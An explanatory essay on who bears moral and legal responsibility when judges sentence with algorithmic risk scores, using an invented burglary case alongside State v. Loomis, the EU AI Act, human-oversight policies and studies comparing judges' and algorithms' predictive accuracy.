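# Moral responsibility for sentencing and other high-stakes decisions informed by AI

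## What does it mean to be responsible for a sentence that an algorithm informed?

Judges, parole boards and other officials now often have a computer's estimate of risk when they make decisions about people's liberty. In the criminal courts, the estimate is usually of whether a defendant will commit another offence or miss a court date. The law generally leaves the final decision to a person, an arrangement that writers on AI call a human in the loop. People disagree about what that person's role amounts to. Someone is morally responsible for an act or outcome when their relation to it makes it fitting to credit, question, praise or blame them for it. A judge who reads a score and then passes sentence might bear this responsibility for the sentence in full, in part or hardly at all.

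In an invented case, Judge Hollis must sentence Webb, a 24-year-old who has pleaded guilty to burglary. The statute allows two to five years, and on the facts of the offence Hollis is inclined to give three. A risk assessment tool rates Webb 8 out of 10 for reoffending. She gives him four years and explains in court that his high risk is part of the reason. The rating was wrong for Webb, who would not have reoffended if released after three years. We can stipulate this in an invented case, but nobody could establish it in a real one, because a man in prison cannot show what he would have done outside.

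### What the tool adds

These tools use facts about a person, such as age, past arrests and convictions, and sometimes answers to questions about work, housing or drug use. A formula that developers have fitted to the records of earlier defendants turns those facts into a risk score, a number or category that estimates how likely the person is to reoffend or miss court. Scales differ between tools. Suppose Hollis's tool ranks people against a reference group and divides the ranking into ten equal parts. Webb's score of 8 then means that he ranks above roughly 70 per cent of the group, not that he has an 80 per cent chance of reoffending. Suppose also that police rearrested fifty-five of every hundred earlier defendants with an 8 within two years. The other forty-five had the same score but were not rearrested, so the score can be correct about the group and still mislead Hollis about Webb.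 It can also be wrong because a clerk has entered another man's arrest in Webb's record.

A recommendation such as "release", "detain" or "four years" goes further than a risk score because it advises the judge on what to do. Data about rearrest can't produce that advice unless someone also decides how much risk is too much and what a year of a person's liberty is worth. A judge who receives only a score decides these things herself, at least on paper, but a recommendation reflects what the developers, or the officials who set the thresholds, have already decided.

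A sentencing judge also has to weigh more than risk. She asks what Webb deserves, which depends on the harm he did and how far he was to blame for it. She may consider whether the sentence will deter other people from burglary. She may also find reason for mercy, such as his remorse or a dying parent, and give him less than he deserves. A prediction of reoffending bears mainly on a different aim, protecting the public by keeping him locked up, which can conflict with the others. For example, youth tends to raise a person's predicted risk, yet many judges treat it as a reason for leniency.

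In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979), the philosopher James Moor distinguished decisions made under clear standards from those made under fuzzy ones. A bet on a horse is right or wrong, so after enough races we can judge the bettor by his record, and his reasons hardly matter. A professor's grades leave no such record, so anyone judging the professor's competence has to look at the justifications. A prediction that police will arrest Webb again can be checked like a bet. The choice of a four-year sentence can't be checked that way, and Moor himself counted judicial decisions among the fuzzy ones. A tool could therefore have an excellent record of predicting reoffending without having any record of choosing the right sentence.

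### Control and knowledge

Most accounts of moral responsibility include two conditions. As Goetze describes them in *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (Blog of the APA, 2023), a person must have been in control of the actions that caused the outcome and in a position to know what they were doing.

Hollis seems to meet the control condition easily, since nobody coerced her and she could have given three years. But the power to do otherwise may not be the best measure of control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* traces a line of argument, beginning with Harry Frankfurt's 1969 examples, that what matters is how the person actually came to act. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza call the relevant power guidance control. A person has it when her action results from her own decision process and that process responds to reasons. The process need not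 respond to every good reason, but its responses must form an understandable pattern.

This version is harder for Hollis to meet. Suppose Webb's lawyer had shown that one of the arrests in the record belonged to somebody else. If Hollis would then have discounted the 8, she was guiding the decision. If she adds a year for every 8 whatever anyone tells her, her formal power to depart from the score gives her much less control than it appears to. That would not clear her of responsibility, though. Philosophers often trace responsibility back to an earlier choice, such as a drunk driver's free choice to get drunk before losing control of the car. A judge who sentences by rote may likewise have freely chosen, at some point, to work that way.

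Hollis had no control over whether the rating was right. A colleague might reason exactly as she did and give another man with an 8 the same extra year, but that man really would have offended again. Some philosophers hold that the two judges are equally praiseworthy or blameworthy, because only their motives and choices count. Others accept moral luck, the view that the outcome can also make a difference. Anyone who blames Hollis simply because the score was wrong about Webb has accepted moral luck, probably without realizing it.

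Hollis has a better excuse under the knowledge condition, but its strength depends on what went wrong. A person who flips a switch with no reason to expect an explosion is usually not to blame for the explosion. Hollis is not in that position if Webb was merely one of the forty-five. She knew, or should have known, that many men with an 8 do not reoffend, and she added the year anyway. Judges ordinarily don't know which men will stay out of trouble, with or without a computer. She has to defend her willingness to accept that rate of error for the sake of the added protection.

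A clerical mistake is different, because Hollis might have caught it. On the everyday view, she is to blame if a careful judge would have checked. Gideon Rosen, Michael Zimmerman and Neil Levy defend a much stricter condition for blame, on which ignorance is blameworthy only if it results from something the person did while knowing it was wrong. They would excuse Hollis if it never occurred to her that the file might contain an error and she had never knowingly skipped a check. That seems too lenient for someone with power over other people's liberty, though the argument for it is hard to refute.

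Many judges also cannot see how a risk score is produced. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) cites a 2016 investigation of risk scores in American courts, which showed that judges did not fully understand how the tool calculated its probabilities, partly because the algorithm was proprietary. The judge is not at fault for the company's secrecy, but she still chose to rely on a score she could not examine.

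### Attributability, answerability and accountability

Even if Hollis meets both conditions well enough, whether she is responsible has no single answer, because "responsible" covers more than one relation between a person and what she does. Gary Watson separated two of them in 1996. A decision is attributable to someone when it expresses her own judgment and values. Accountability involves other people's demands on her and their adverse response when she fails to meet them. Because blame and sanctions can hurt, accountability raises questions of fairness that attributability does not. Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, added answerability, which applies when others can properly ask a person for her reasons and assess them.

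Webb's sentence rests on at least two judgments. The first is that a man at high risk should stay in prison longer, which is easily attributed to Hollis if she believes it. The second is that Webb is such a man, which she took from the tool. Zeiser (2024), in *Owning Decisions*, argues that decision-support systems make it hard to identify the people whose value judgments a decision reflects, and that this is primarily a problem of attributability. According to Zeiser, the problem is most obvious when a system recommends an action, but it also arises when the system only supplies descriptive information. If the tool had recommended four years and Hollis had merely signed, even the judgment that risk justifies a longer term might not have been hers.

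The judge remains answerable for the sentence. Webb's lawyer can ask why he got four years, and she is the right person to ask. She can explain why she thinks risk matters and how much weight she gave it. But if the lawyer asks why Webb scored an 8, she may be able to say only that the tool produced that score. The mistake lies in the score, so she may owe Webb an explanation of it and have only a poor one to give.

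Whether it would be fair to blame her is a separate question. The sentence is largely her own and she must explain it, but blaming her for Webb's lost year seems harsh if she read the documentation, invited the defence to contest the score and gave it modest weight. By contrast, a judge who copies a recommended term without reading the file is an obvious candidate for a reprimand, even though the sentence reflects almost nothing of what he thinks about the defendant and so is barely attributable to him.

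Angela Smith doubts that these are different kinds of responsibility. *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (Smith 2012), a reply to Shoemaker's article with the same main title, argues that answerability is the only kind. Shoemaker describes a husband who gives his wife her least favourite flowers every anniversary, and a husband who has several affairs. He thinks the wife holds the husband responsible in a different sense in each case. Smith thinks the sense is the same and the second failure is simply worse. She ties responsibility to a person's evaluative judgments. By that test, Hollis is clearly answerable for judging that an 8 from this tool was a good enough reason to take a year of Webb's life, even though she could not have worked out the 8 herself. Smith may well be right about the theory, but the separate words are still useful in court, because knowing whose judgment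 a sentence expressed does not settle whether that person deserves blame.

### Law and office

Legal responsibility has its own rules, and Smith notes that liability to legal punishment may have conditions that moral responsibility lacks. An American judge is generally immune from a suit for damages over a sentence, even a careless one, and an appeal court can set a sentence aside without finding anyone at fault. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score but not to base a sentence on it. In law, the four-year sentence is Hollis's decision because she had the authority to impose it, but this doesn't settle how much of the decision was morally hers.

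People also use "responsibility" for the duties of a job. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes retrospective responsibility, for what a person has done, from the prospective responsibilities that come with a role. As a judge, Hollis must hear both sides, consider the individual and give reasons. Breaching those duties is one reason to blame her, but she has them whether or not she is to blame for anything. If the clerical error is discovered, somebody has to correct it, and she may have to act even if nobody could have expected her to spot it earlier. Goetze compares the makers and users of automated systems to parents, whom we expect to apologise and make amends for what a child has done without blaming them as if they had done it themselves. The comparison fits a judge who relied on a tool in good faith.

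### Where the worry came from

The objection to computers as judges is older than the tools courts now use. Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, raised it in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). In a passage that *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024) reproduces, he wrote that computers can make judicial decisions, and may even make correct ones, but "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He argued that nobody should give them the task. When John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, read the book as a denial that computers could reason as powerfully as people, Weizenbaum replied in *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976) that he saw no way to put a bound on the intelligence a computer could attain. He held that a computer's experience of the world must differ from a person's, so its intelligence would remain alien to certain human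 affairs.

Moor replied that this confuses lack of information with lack of competence. A foreign doctor may treat people better than anyone in their own community can. Whether a computer can judge well has to be tested, and it might one day offer justifications as good as an expert's. This reply works against the idea that an outsider must judge badly, but it is weaker against Weizenbaum's other worry. Using the example of computer psychotherapy, Weizenbaum explained to McCarthy that patients might recover and still learn to regard themselves as mere objects. A defendant given a perfectly accurate sentence could likewise complain of learning to see themselves that way.

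A shorter and better-known statement of the worry appears on a page said to come from an internal IBM training session in 1979. It begins "A computer can never be held accountable" and concludes that a computer must therefore never make a management decision. According to *A computer can never be held accountable* (Willison, 2025), the image seems to have first appeared online in 2017, IBM's archivists could not find the document, and the person who posted it reported losing the original in a flood in 2019. The argument does not depend on the page's uncertain origin, but it gives Hollis little help, because she made the decision herself, as that rule requires, with the computer's number in front of her.

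Goetze insists that accuracy does not remove the need for someone to be accountable, since even the most accurate system can err. Goetze also reviews the argument that automated decisions open a responsibility gap, in which nobody meets the conditions for blame. Moor accepted that computers are not morally responsible, but argued that if they drove far more safely than people, and accidents soared whenever a human overrode them, there would be a persuasive moral case for removing the override.

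Hollis faces the same pressure. Suppose she and the tool each predict which of a hundred defendants will reoffend, and the tool is right about seventy and she about sixty. If both are right about the same fifty, the tool alone is right about twenty and she alone about ten. By always preferring her own view, she would give up twenty correct predictions to gain ten. A different overlap would change how often they disagree, but the tool would still be right about ten more defendants than she is. She does better by departing from it only if she can identify enough of the cases in which she is right and it is wrong. As the tool becomes more accurate, there are fewer such cases and she has more reason to follow it. But the more regularly she follows it, the harder it becomes to say what she has contributed to the judgment that a man like Webb is dangerous.

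## What does the law require of the human who decides?

Nearly all the rules keep the decision with a person, but they differ greatly in what they require of that person. Some forbid only decisions made with no human involvement. Others limit how much a score may count, or require that the person have the training and authority to reject it. Judge Hollis, who gave Webb an extra year because of his score of 8, would satisfy some of these rules and break others.

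### State v. Loomis

The best-known ruling is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors in La Crosse County charged Loomis with five offences and alleged that he drove the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting and said he had driven the car only afterwards. He pleaded guilty to two of the lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and operating a vehicle without its owner's consent. The prosecution dropped the rest, on the understanding that the judge could still consider them at sentencing.

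The presentence report included Loomis's results from COMPAS, a risk assessment tool that Northpointe had designed to help corrections staff place offenders and plan their supervision and treatment. COMPAS uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to produce three scores from one to ten, for pretrial risk, general reoffending and violent reoffending. Loomis scored high on all three. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether the offender should go to prison. The prosecutor still cited them as sentencing factors. Judge Scott Horne told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "at high risk to the community". He ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history (including his history under supervision) and the risk assessment. His two consecutive sentences totaled six years in prison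 and five years of supervision after release.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that a court using COMPAS did not know how the tool compared a defendant with other people, or even whether those people came from Wisconsin. Horne refused. He said he had used the scores to corroborate his other findings, and that without them the sentence "would have been exactly the same".

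Loomis argued on appeal that the use of COMPAS denied him due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal procedure. He said he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information, but could not check the accuracy of a score whose formula Northpointe treated as a trade secret. The court answered that he could check the information used to calculate it. His report listed 21 questions with their answers, including that police had arrested him twelve times, and he could correct the answers or argue that the scores were wrong. Checking the answers would help Webb if a clerk had put another man's arrest in his file, but it wouldn't help him show that the formula gave arrests too much weight.

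Loomis also claimed a right to an individual sentence, rather than one based on how a group of similar people had behaved. The justices accepted that COMPAS can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual. They also accepted that a sentence determined by the score would raise a due process problem. But they thought a judge who considered the score alongside other evidence would know more about the defendant, and they expected judges to use their discretion in each case. They cited guidance in which Wisconsin's corrections department predicted that its staff would disagree with the tool in about 10 per cent of cases.

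Loomis's last due process claim concerned gender. The parties disputed how COMPAS takes gender into account. The court held that a tool would misclassify both men and women if it did not account for the difference in their reoffending rates. Loomis had not brought a separate equal protection claim or shown that Horne relied on gender.

The court upheld the sentence but restricted how judges may use COMPAS. They may consider a score when deciding whether to divert a low-risk offender from prison, whether someone can be supervised safely in the community, and what conditions to impose. The score may not be the deciding factor in whether community supervision would be safe, and judges may not use it to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. They must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. If Hollis were a judge in Wisconsin,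 she would have broken these rules by using the score of 8 to lengthen Webb's sentence.

These limits seem hard to satisfy all at once. If a low score can help a defendant avoid prison, a defendant with a higher score may go to prison partly because of it. Horne had mentioned the risk assessment when he ruled out probation, which is a decision about imprisonment. The justices avoided the difficulty by finding that he had given the score "little or no weight".

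They also ordered that any presentence report with a COMPAS assessment state these limits and give the judge five warnings:

- Northpointe has invoked its trade secrets to avoid disclosing how it weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores come from group data and cannot identify a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
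- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet completed a study validating it for Wisconsin. Such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.
- Its developers intended it for corrections decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

Two justices who agreed with the result wrote separately. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack objected that the majority had used "consider" and "rely" interchangeably. In her view, a judge may weigh the score with other factors but may not depend on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wanted judges to explain on the record the strengths, weaknesses and relevance of any tool they considered. She admitted that the court had not understood COMPAS. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and received few answers, yet the court had refused a brief from Northpointe.

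The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, so the ruling binds only Wisconsin's courts. Other states have gone further in using these tools, and the Wisconsin justices noted that Kentucky requires sentencing judges to consider the results of a risk assessment.

The outcome for Loomis depended heavily on Horne's assurance that the score had not affected the sentence. If that was true, the sentence was Horne's own and the score was of no use to him. But he may have had no way of finding out if he was wrong, because he could not go back and sentence Loomis without having seen the score.

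### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes most tools that assist judges as high-risk rather than banning them, which places duties on the companies that supply them and the organisations that use them. The high-risk uses listed in Annex III include helping a judicial authority to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to the facts of a particular case. A separate entry covers tools that law enforcement authorities use to assess a person's risk of offending or reoffending, as long as the assessment does not rest solely on profiling. The Act's definition of law enforcement includes carrying out criminal penalties, so a prison service's risk score could come under this entry, and a score intended for judges could come under the first. Some listed tools are not classed as high-risk because they perform only a narrow or preparatory task, but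 this exception never covers a system that profiles people.

The Act opens with explanatory paragraphs called recitals. One of them also says that AI may support judges but not replace them, because the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity". Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital imposes no duty by itself. The binding rules on oversight are in Articles 14 and 26.

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 14* reproduces the first of these. High-risk systems must be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The article also lists what overseers must be able to do, so far as is appropriate and proportionate. They need to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly and stop it if necessary. They must be free not to use it, or to disregard or override its output, in a particular case. They must also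 be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to give automated advice more weight than the evidence warrants and to neglect other information.

The AI Act is unusual among statutes in naming a psychological bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise how it does so. The duty to enable awareness of the bias falls mainly on providers, the companies that develop the systems, although automation bias also depends on the setting in which people use them. They also question whether awareness is enough. A provider can warn about automation bias in Hollis's manual, but it can't give her more time for each case or another judge to discuss the score with.

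The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a police database. Before an authority acts on a match, at least two competent people must normally verify it separately, although EU or national law can make exceptions, including for law enforcement. The Act has no equivalent rule for risk scores, so a single judge is enough.

Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use a system. In Hollis's case, the deployer would probably be the court or the body that administers it. A deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must also monitor how the system works and, in general, tell people when a high-risk system helps to make a decision about them. Under Article 86, a person significantly affected by such a decision can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation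 of the system's role in it, so Webb would be entitled to more than a list of his own answers.

None of these duties applies to sentencing tools yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but six days earlier the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them. According to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the duties will apply to the uses listed in Annex III, including the administration of justice, from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products that already have their own safety laws from 2 August 2028. EU legislators said they postponed the duties because technical standards and national governance were running late.

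The Omnibus did not change what Article 14 requires, but it did weaken a general duty on staff knowledge of AI. Organisations must now take measures to support that knowledge but no longer have to ensure it. Once Article 26 applies, courts will still have to choose competent overseers. Tools already in use by December 2027 come under the high-risk rules only if their designs change significantly, although the 2024 text gave tools intended for public authorities a final deadline of August 2030 to comply.

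### When is a decision "solely" automated?

Older European rules already apply. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that a law authorises. The Law Enforcement Directive of 2016, rather than the GDPR, covers the authorities' use of personal data to prosecute crimes or carry out penalties. Its Article 11 requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. National or EU law may authorise exceptions but must at least give the person a right to human intervention.

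These rules give little protection to someone in Webb's position, because a judge was already involved. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, points out that a human already makes the final decision in most high-stakes public cases, and that the ban, read literally, would not apply even if the human's involvement were only token. European data protection regulators responded to this weakness with guidance on the GDPR that requires the involvement to be meaningful.

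The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, which argued that it had only supplied a score and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. It reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in borrowers' legal protection, because the lender would have to answer for a score it could not explain and the company that could explain it would deny having made a decision.

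Hollis can't explain Webb's score of 8 either. The SCHUFA ruling raises the possibility that a score legally counts as the decision, even though a judge signs the sentence. But the court was interpreting the GDPR in a dispute about credit, and it did not decide how the same words should apply to the criminal courts. The test, whether the decision draws strongly on the score, would also be hard to apply there. Hollis drew on the score for one of Webb's four years. A judge who adds a year for every 8, whatever else is in the file, draws on the score more strongly, even though both judges add one year.

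### Virginia, China, and England and Wales

Virginia passed a short statute on the subject in 2025, House Bill 1642, which covers decisions from pretrial release and prosecution to sentencing, parole and rehabilitation. The judicial officer or other person responsible for such a decision must make it, and a human decision-maker must be involved. Defendants can challenge an AI tool's recommendation or prediction in any way the law already permits. The statute doesn't specify how much involvement is enough, so Hollis would easily comply, and it seems that a judge who glanced at a recommended term and imposed it would too.

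The Chinese Supreme People's Court addressed responsibility more directly in a December 2022 opinion on AI in the courts. The court said that AI may not replace judges in deciding cases, however far the technology develops. AI results are for reference only, and judicial responsibility ultimately rests with the person who decides. Users may refuse AI assistance or stop using it at any time. But the opinion also encourages courts to develop AI that warns when a judgment deviates from the expected pattern. A Chinese judge may therefore be free to ignore the system's help but still have to explain the result to a supervisor, which makes that freedom less secure.

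In England and Wales, judges have guidance rather than a statute on their own use of AI. The version the judiciary issued in October 2025 makes them personally responsible for material produced in their name. It mainly covers chatbots and similar software, which can invent legal cases, rather than the risk assessments that probation officers prepare. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 covers automated decisions in general, and treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. The Act puts the regulators' idea of meaningful involvement into statute, but courts must still work out what it means for a judge who is given a risk score.

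### Can judges do what the rules expect?

A court that has to provide human oversight under the AI Act might give the job to the judges who use the tool. A judge would review each output and decide whether to defer to it, disregard it or override it. *Judges-in-the-loop?* (Banks, 2026) assesses the professional responsibilities, skills, motivations and biases that judges bring to this work. Banks concludes that the task is too big for judges alone and proposes a different way of involving them.

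That conclusion is plausible even for a conscientious judge. Hollis has all the authority that Article 26 requires, since she can reject any score. The competence requirement is harder to meet, because she sees one defendant at a time and may never learn what became of most of them. If the tool overrates the risk that young burglars pose throughout the state, she is unlikely to discover it from Webb's file. Someone other than the sentencing judge might find the error in an afternoon, using the records of several thousand defendants.

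Green found the same misplaced confidence in many other policies. He collected 41 documents from around the world on human oversight of government algorithms, including laws, proposed laws, official guidance and material on particular risk assessment tools. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by automated means. Fourteen, including the *Loomis* ruling and the manuals for several risk tools, emphasise that the official keeps her discretion. The remaining seven require human involvement to be meaningful. None defines the word precisely, but together they suggest that the official must be able to override the algorithm, understand how it works and consider all the relevant information without depending on the algorithm.

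The first of Green's two objections to these policies is that most of the evidence suggests people cannot do what the policies ask, since they often defer to bad advice and tend to override algorithms in the wrong cases. Part of the problem is that an agency usually adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the agency's staff, and then asks the same staff to catch the algorithm's mistakes, even though judging whether a prediction is sound can be harder than making one.

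Green's second objection is that requiring a human in the loop lets an agency buy a poor algorithm and reassure the public that someone will check it. If the algorithm then causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame that person. His example is the wrongful arrest of a Black man in Detroit after a faulty facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although he had acknowledged that the system was wrong about 96 per cent of the time. Green thinks the chief and the vendors were more responsible than the officers, because they had decided to use the system.

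Green applies both objections to *Loomis*. The Wisconsin court relied on judges' discretion to deal with a tool whose accuracy and fairness it doubted, when it could have kept the scores out of sentencing until the tool improved. He also finds the ruling contradictory. If judges may use a score only to confirm sentences they would have passed anyway, there is no reason to have it, because it can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences.

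This is a fair criticism of how the court decided Loomis's own case, but it is less convincing against the rule that other factors must independently support the sentence. Those factors often support more than one choice. For an offender on probation, weekly and monthly reporting might both be reasonable, and a judge might choose weekly because the offender's score is high. The score then changes the outcome without being the only thing that justifies it.

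Green would replace reliance on the individual overseer with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would have to justify in writing its choice to use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions before using it. Some uses would be prohibited. For the rest, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Trustworthiness depends on rigorous testing for the task, openness about the algorithm's code and data, and the stakes. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide without it. Even a trustworthy algorithm would have only a limited part in such a decision, and only to the extent that research showed it helped. Sentencing needs a lot of discretion, so under this scheme judges would work without risk scores until somebody had shown that the scores improved their decisions.

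The agency would also have to show that its staff could oversee the algorithm. Green suggests experiments with members of the public and then with practitioners, followed by monitoring once the tool is in use. The public or a democratically accountable body would have to approve the agency's case. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has a similar procedure for surveillance technology. City departments report to the City Council, which votes after a public meeting.

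These are good reasons not to treat a human in the loop as proof that a tool is safe, but weaker reasons to drop the requirement. Green does not want algorithms to decide alone. He acknowledges that discretion lets officials respond to circumstances that no rule anticipated, and he calls it an open question how much oversight could improve with better design. Asking people to make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's advice has shown some promise, and in one evaluation of a child-welfare tool, staff overrode many of the tool's errors.

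Green judges the requirement mostly by whether it improves outcomes, but it also serves other purposes. Somebody has to hear Webb's lawyer explain that the arrest on Webb's record belongs to another man, and somebody has to give reasons that an appeal court can examine. A city council can't do either when it approves a tool, but unlike Hollis, it can refuse to buy one that is wrong too often. The two kinds of oversight deal with different mistakes, so a court that uses risk scores needs both. Whether it should use the scores at all depends first on how well they predict, and on whether judges predict better or worse without them.

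## Is the algorithm more accurate than the judge?

Arguments for deferring to an algorithm usually start from the claim that it predicts better than the person deciding. In decades of psychological research, formulas have mostly predicted better than people. *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions* (2018) cites a meta-analysis of 136 studies of health and behaviour, in which mechanical predictions were on average 10 per cent more accurate than human ones. But in the three studies of reoffending that tracked accuracy, people and formulas did about equally well. The general result is therefore a weak guide to the courts, where the comparison depends on the tool, the judges and what they are trying to predict.

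### How well the tools predict

The simplest measure of a tool's accuracy is the share of its predictions that are correct, but this can mislead. If only five in a hundred defendants reoffend, a tool that rates everyone as safe is right 95 per cent of the time but identifies none of the people who reoffend. The share also depends on the score chosen as the cut-off for predicting a new offence. Researchers therefore often report the AUC, or area under the curve, which doesn't depend on any one cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not.

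Suppose a court released five men. Two reoffended, and their risk scores were 9 and 4. Three did not, and their scores were 8, 5 and 2. There are six ways to pair a man who reoffended with a man who did not. The man who scored 9 ranks above all three who did not reoffend, but the man who scored 4 ranks above only the one who scored 2. The tool ranked four of the six pairs correctly, so its AUC is 4/6, or about 0.67. Guessing would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

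Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, bring together the main reviews of tools that courts use, which report accuracy as AUC. A tool with an AUC of 0.70 ranks a person who reoffends above one who doesn't in seven pairs out of ten. In a review of nine sentencing tools, the AUC ranged from 0.42, which is worse than guessing, to 0.82. The range was narrower, 0.57 to 0.75, in studies of more than 500 people, where extreme results are less likely to arise by chance. A review of six pretrial tools, including COMPAS, found values from 0.64 to 0.73.

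The AUC measures only how well a tool ranks people by risk. A tool that overstated everyone's chance of reoffending by a third could have the same AUC as one that got the chances right. Judge Hollis needs to know how many men with Webb's score of 8 go on to reoffend. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that very few validation studies report calibration, which is how closely a tool's stated probabilities match what happens.

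Most studies also count rearrests or new convictions rather than crimes. Many crimes never reach the police, and someone who lives in a heavily patrolled area is more likely to be caught than someone who commits the same offence elsewhere. A tool can be good at predicting arrests partly because its predictions reflect where the police patrol. Missed court dates are easier to measure reliably, because the court knows who failed to turn up.

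Few of these tools are AI in the current sense. COMPAS seems to work much like a formula that adds up weighted factors. The Public Safety Assessment, a widely used pretrial tool, has nine factors. Its developers apparently estimated their weights by logistic regression, a standard statistical method, and rounded them to whole numbers. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one advanced machine-learning system in real use, at Pennsylvania's parole board. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, describe another, a New York City bail tool that they helped to develop. Newer methods do not always predict crime better than older ones, perhaps because a short list of facts such as age, charges and past convictions contains few useful patterns for them to find.

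### Why judges are hard to score

An AUC of 0.70 would be a good reason to follow a tool if the judges' own AUC were 0.60, but a poor one if it were 0.80. The judges' AUC is difficult to measure because courts record their decisions, not their predictions.

Researchers can see whether someone reoffends or misses court only if a judge released them. If a judge releases sixty defendants and jails forty, researchers can check her judgment against sixty outcomes, but they can't know what the other forty would have done. They can't safely assume that the forty would have behaved like released defendants with similar files, because the judge may have jailed them for something the file leaves out, such as a gang tattoo. Economists call this the selective labels problem. It affects the algorithm too, since its developers can train and test it only on people whom earlier judges released.

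Judges also weigh more than risk. Hollis might give a short sentence for a minor crime to a man she fully expects to reoffend. A researcher who treats that sentence as a prediction that he won't reoffend will wrongly count it as a mistake. Economists call the aims that such a comparison leaves out "omitted payoffs". The problem is smaller at bail hearings, where the law generally directs judges to focus on the risk of flight or new crime. This is a large part of why the best evidence comes from bail decisions, and why it should be applied to sentencing only with caution.

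In 1977 and 1978, one study avoided the second problem by asking sentencing judges in Essex County, New Jersey, to record their predictions for 960 defendants. According to Ludwig and Mullainathan, the correlation between those predictions and reoffending over the next twenty years was only about 0.2, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If about half the defendants reoffended, that would correspond to an AUC of roughly 0.6. This is towards the lower end of the range for sentencing tools, so some of the tools that might replace judges are no better at predicting reoffending than these judges were.

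Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed a sentencing tool that Virginia introduced in 2003 to divert low-risk offenders from prison. Fewer people would have gone to prison, and for shorter terms, but slightly more would have reoffended. The simulation assumes that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score, so the selective labels problem remains. Even if the assumption holds, the result is a trade of some additional crime for less imprisonment rather than simply a gain in accuracy. Virginia's legislature wanted roughly that trade.

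### The New York bail studies

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known attempt to solve both problems. It used New York City bail cases heard between 2008 and 2013 to train an algorithm to predict which defendants would fail to appear. The algorithm used only information that the judge also had at the hearing.

Their method relies on cases being assigned to judges almost at random, and on some judges being much more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases ninety of a hundred defendants, and a strict judge releases eighty of another, similar hundred. The researchers have the algorithm pick the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's ninety, as if to detain them. They know how the remaining eighty behaved, because the lenient judge released them all. If fewer of these eighty missed court than of the strict judge's eighty,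 the algorithm did better than the strict judge at choosing whom to detain. This comparison can't cover defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, so the researchers tried a range of assumptions for them.

In the simulations, the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent without detaining more people, or cut detention by up to 41.9 per cent without any more crime. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court. A city would have to choose between one of these gains in full and part of each. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) estimates that the full cut in detention would mean about 20,000 fewer people in jail each year in a city that jails around 50,000. Black and Hispanic defendants would benefit most, because they make up nearly 90 per cent of those in jail.

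The judges gave too much weight to the current charge and too little to the defendant's record. They tended to release high-risk defendants whose latest arrest was for something minor, and to detain low-risk defendants who faced a serious charge. Stricter judges drew their extra detainees from all levels of risk, rather than detaining the next most dangerous people. A second model, trained to imitate the judges rather than to predict defendants' behaviour, also did better than the judges. Such a model keeps the general pattern of the judges' decisions but loses much of the day-to-day variation, so a good part of that variation probably did not improve their decisions.

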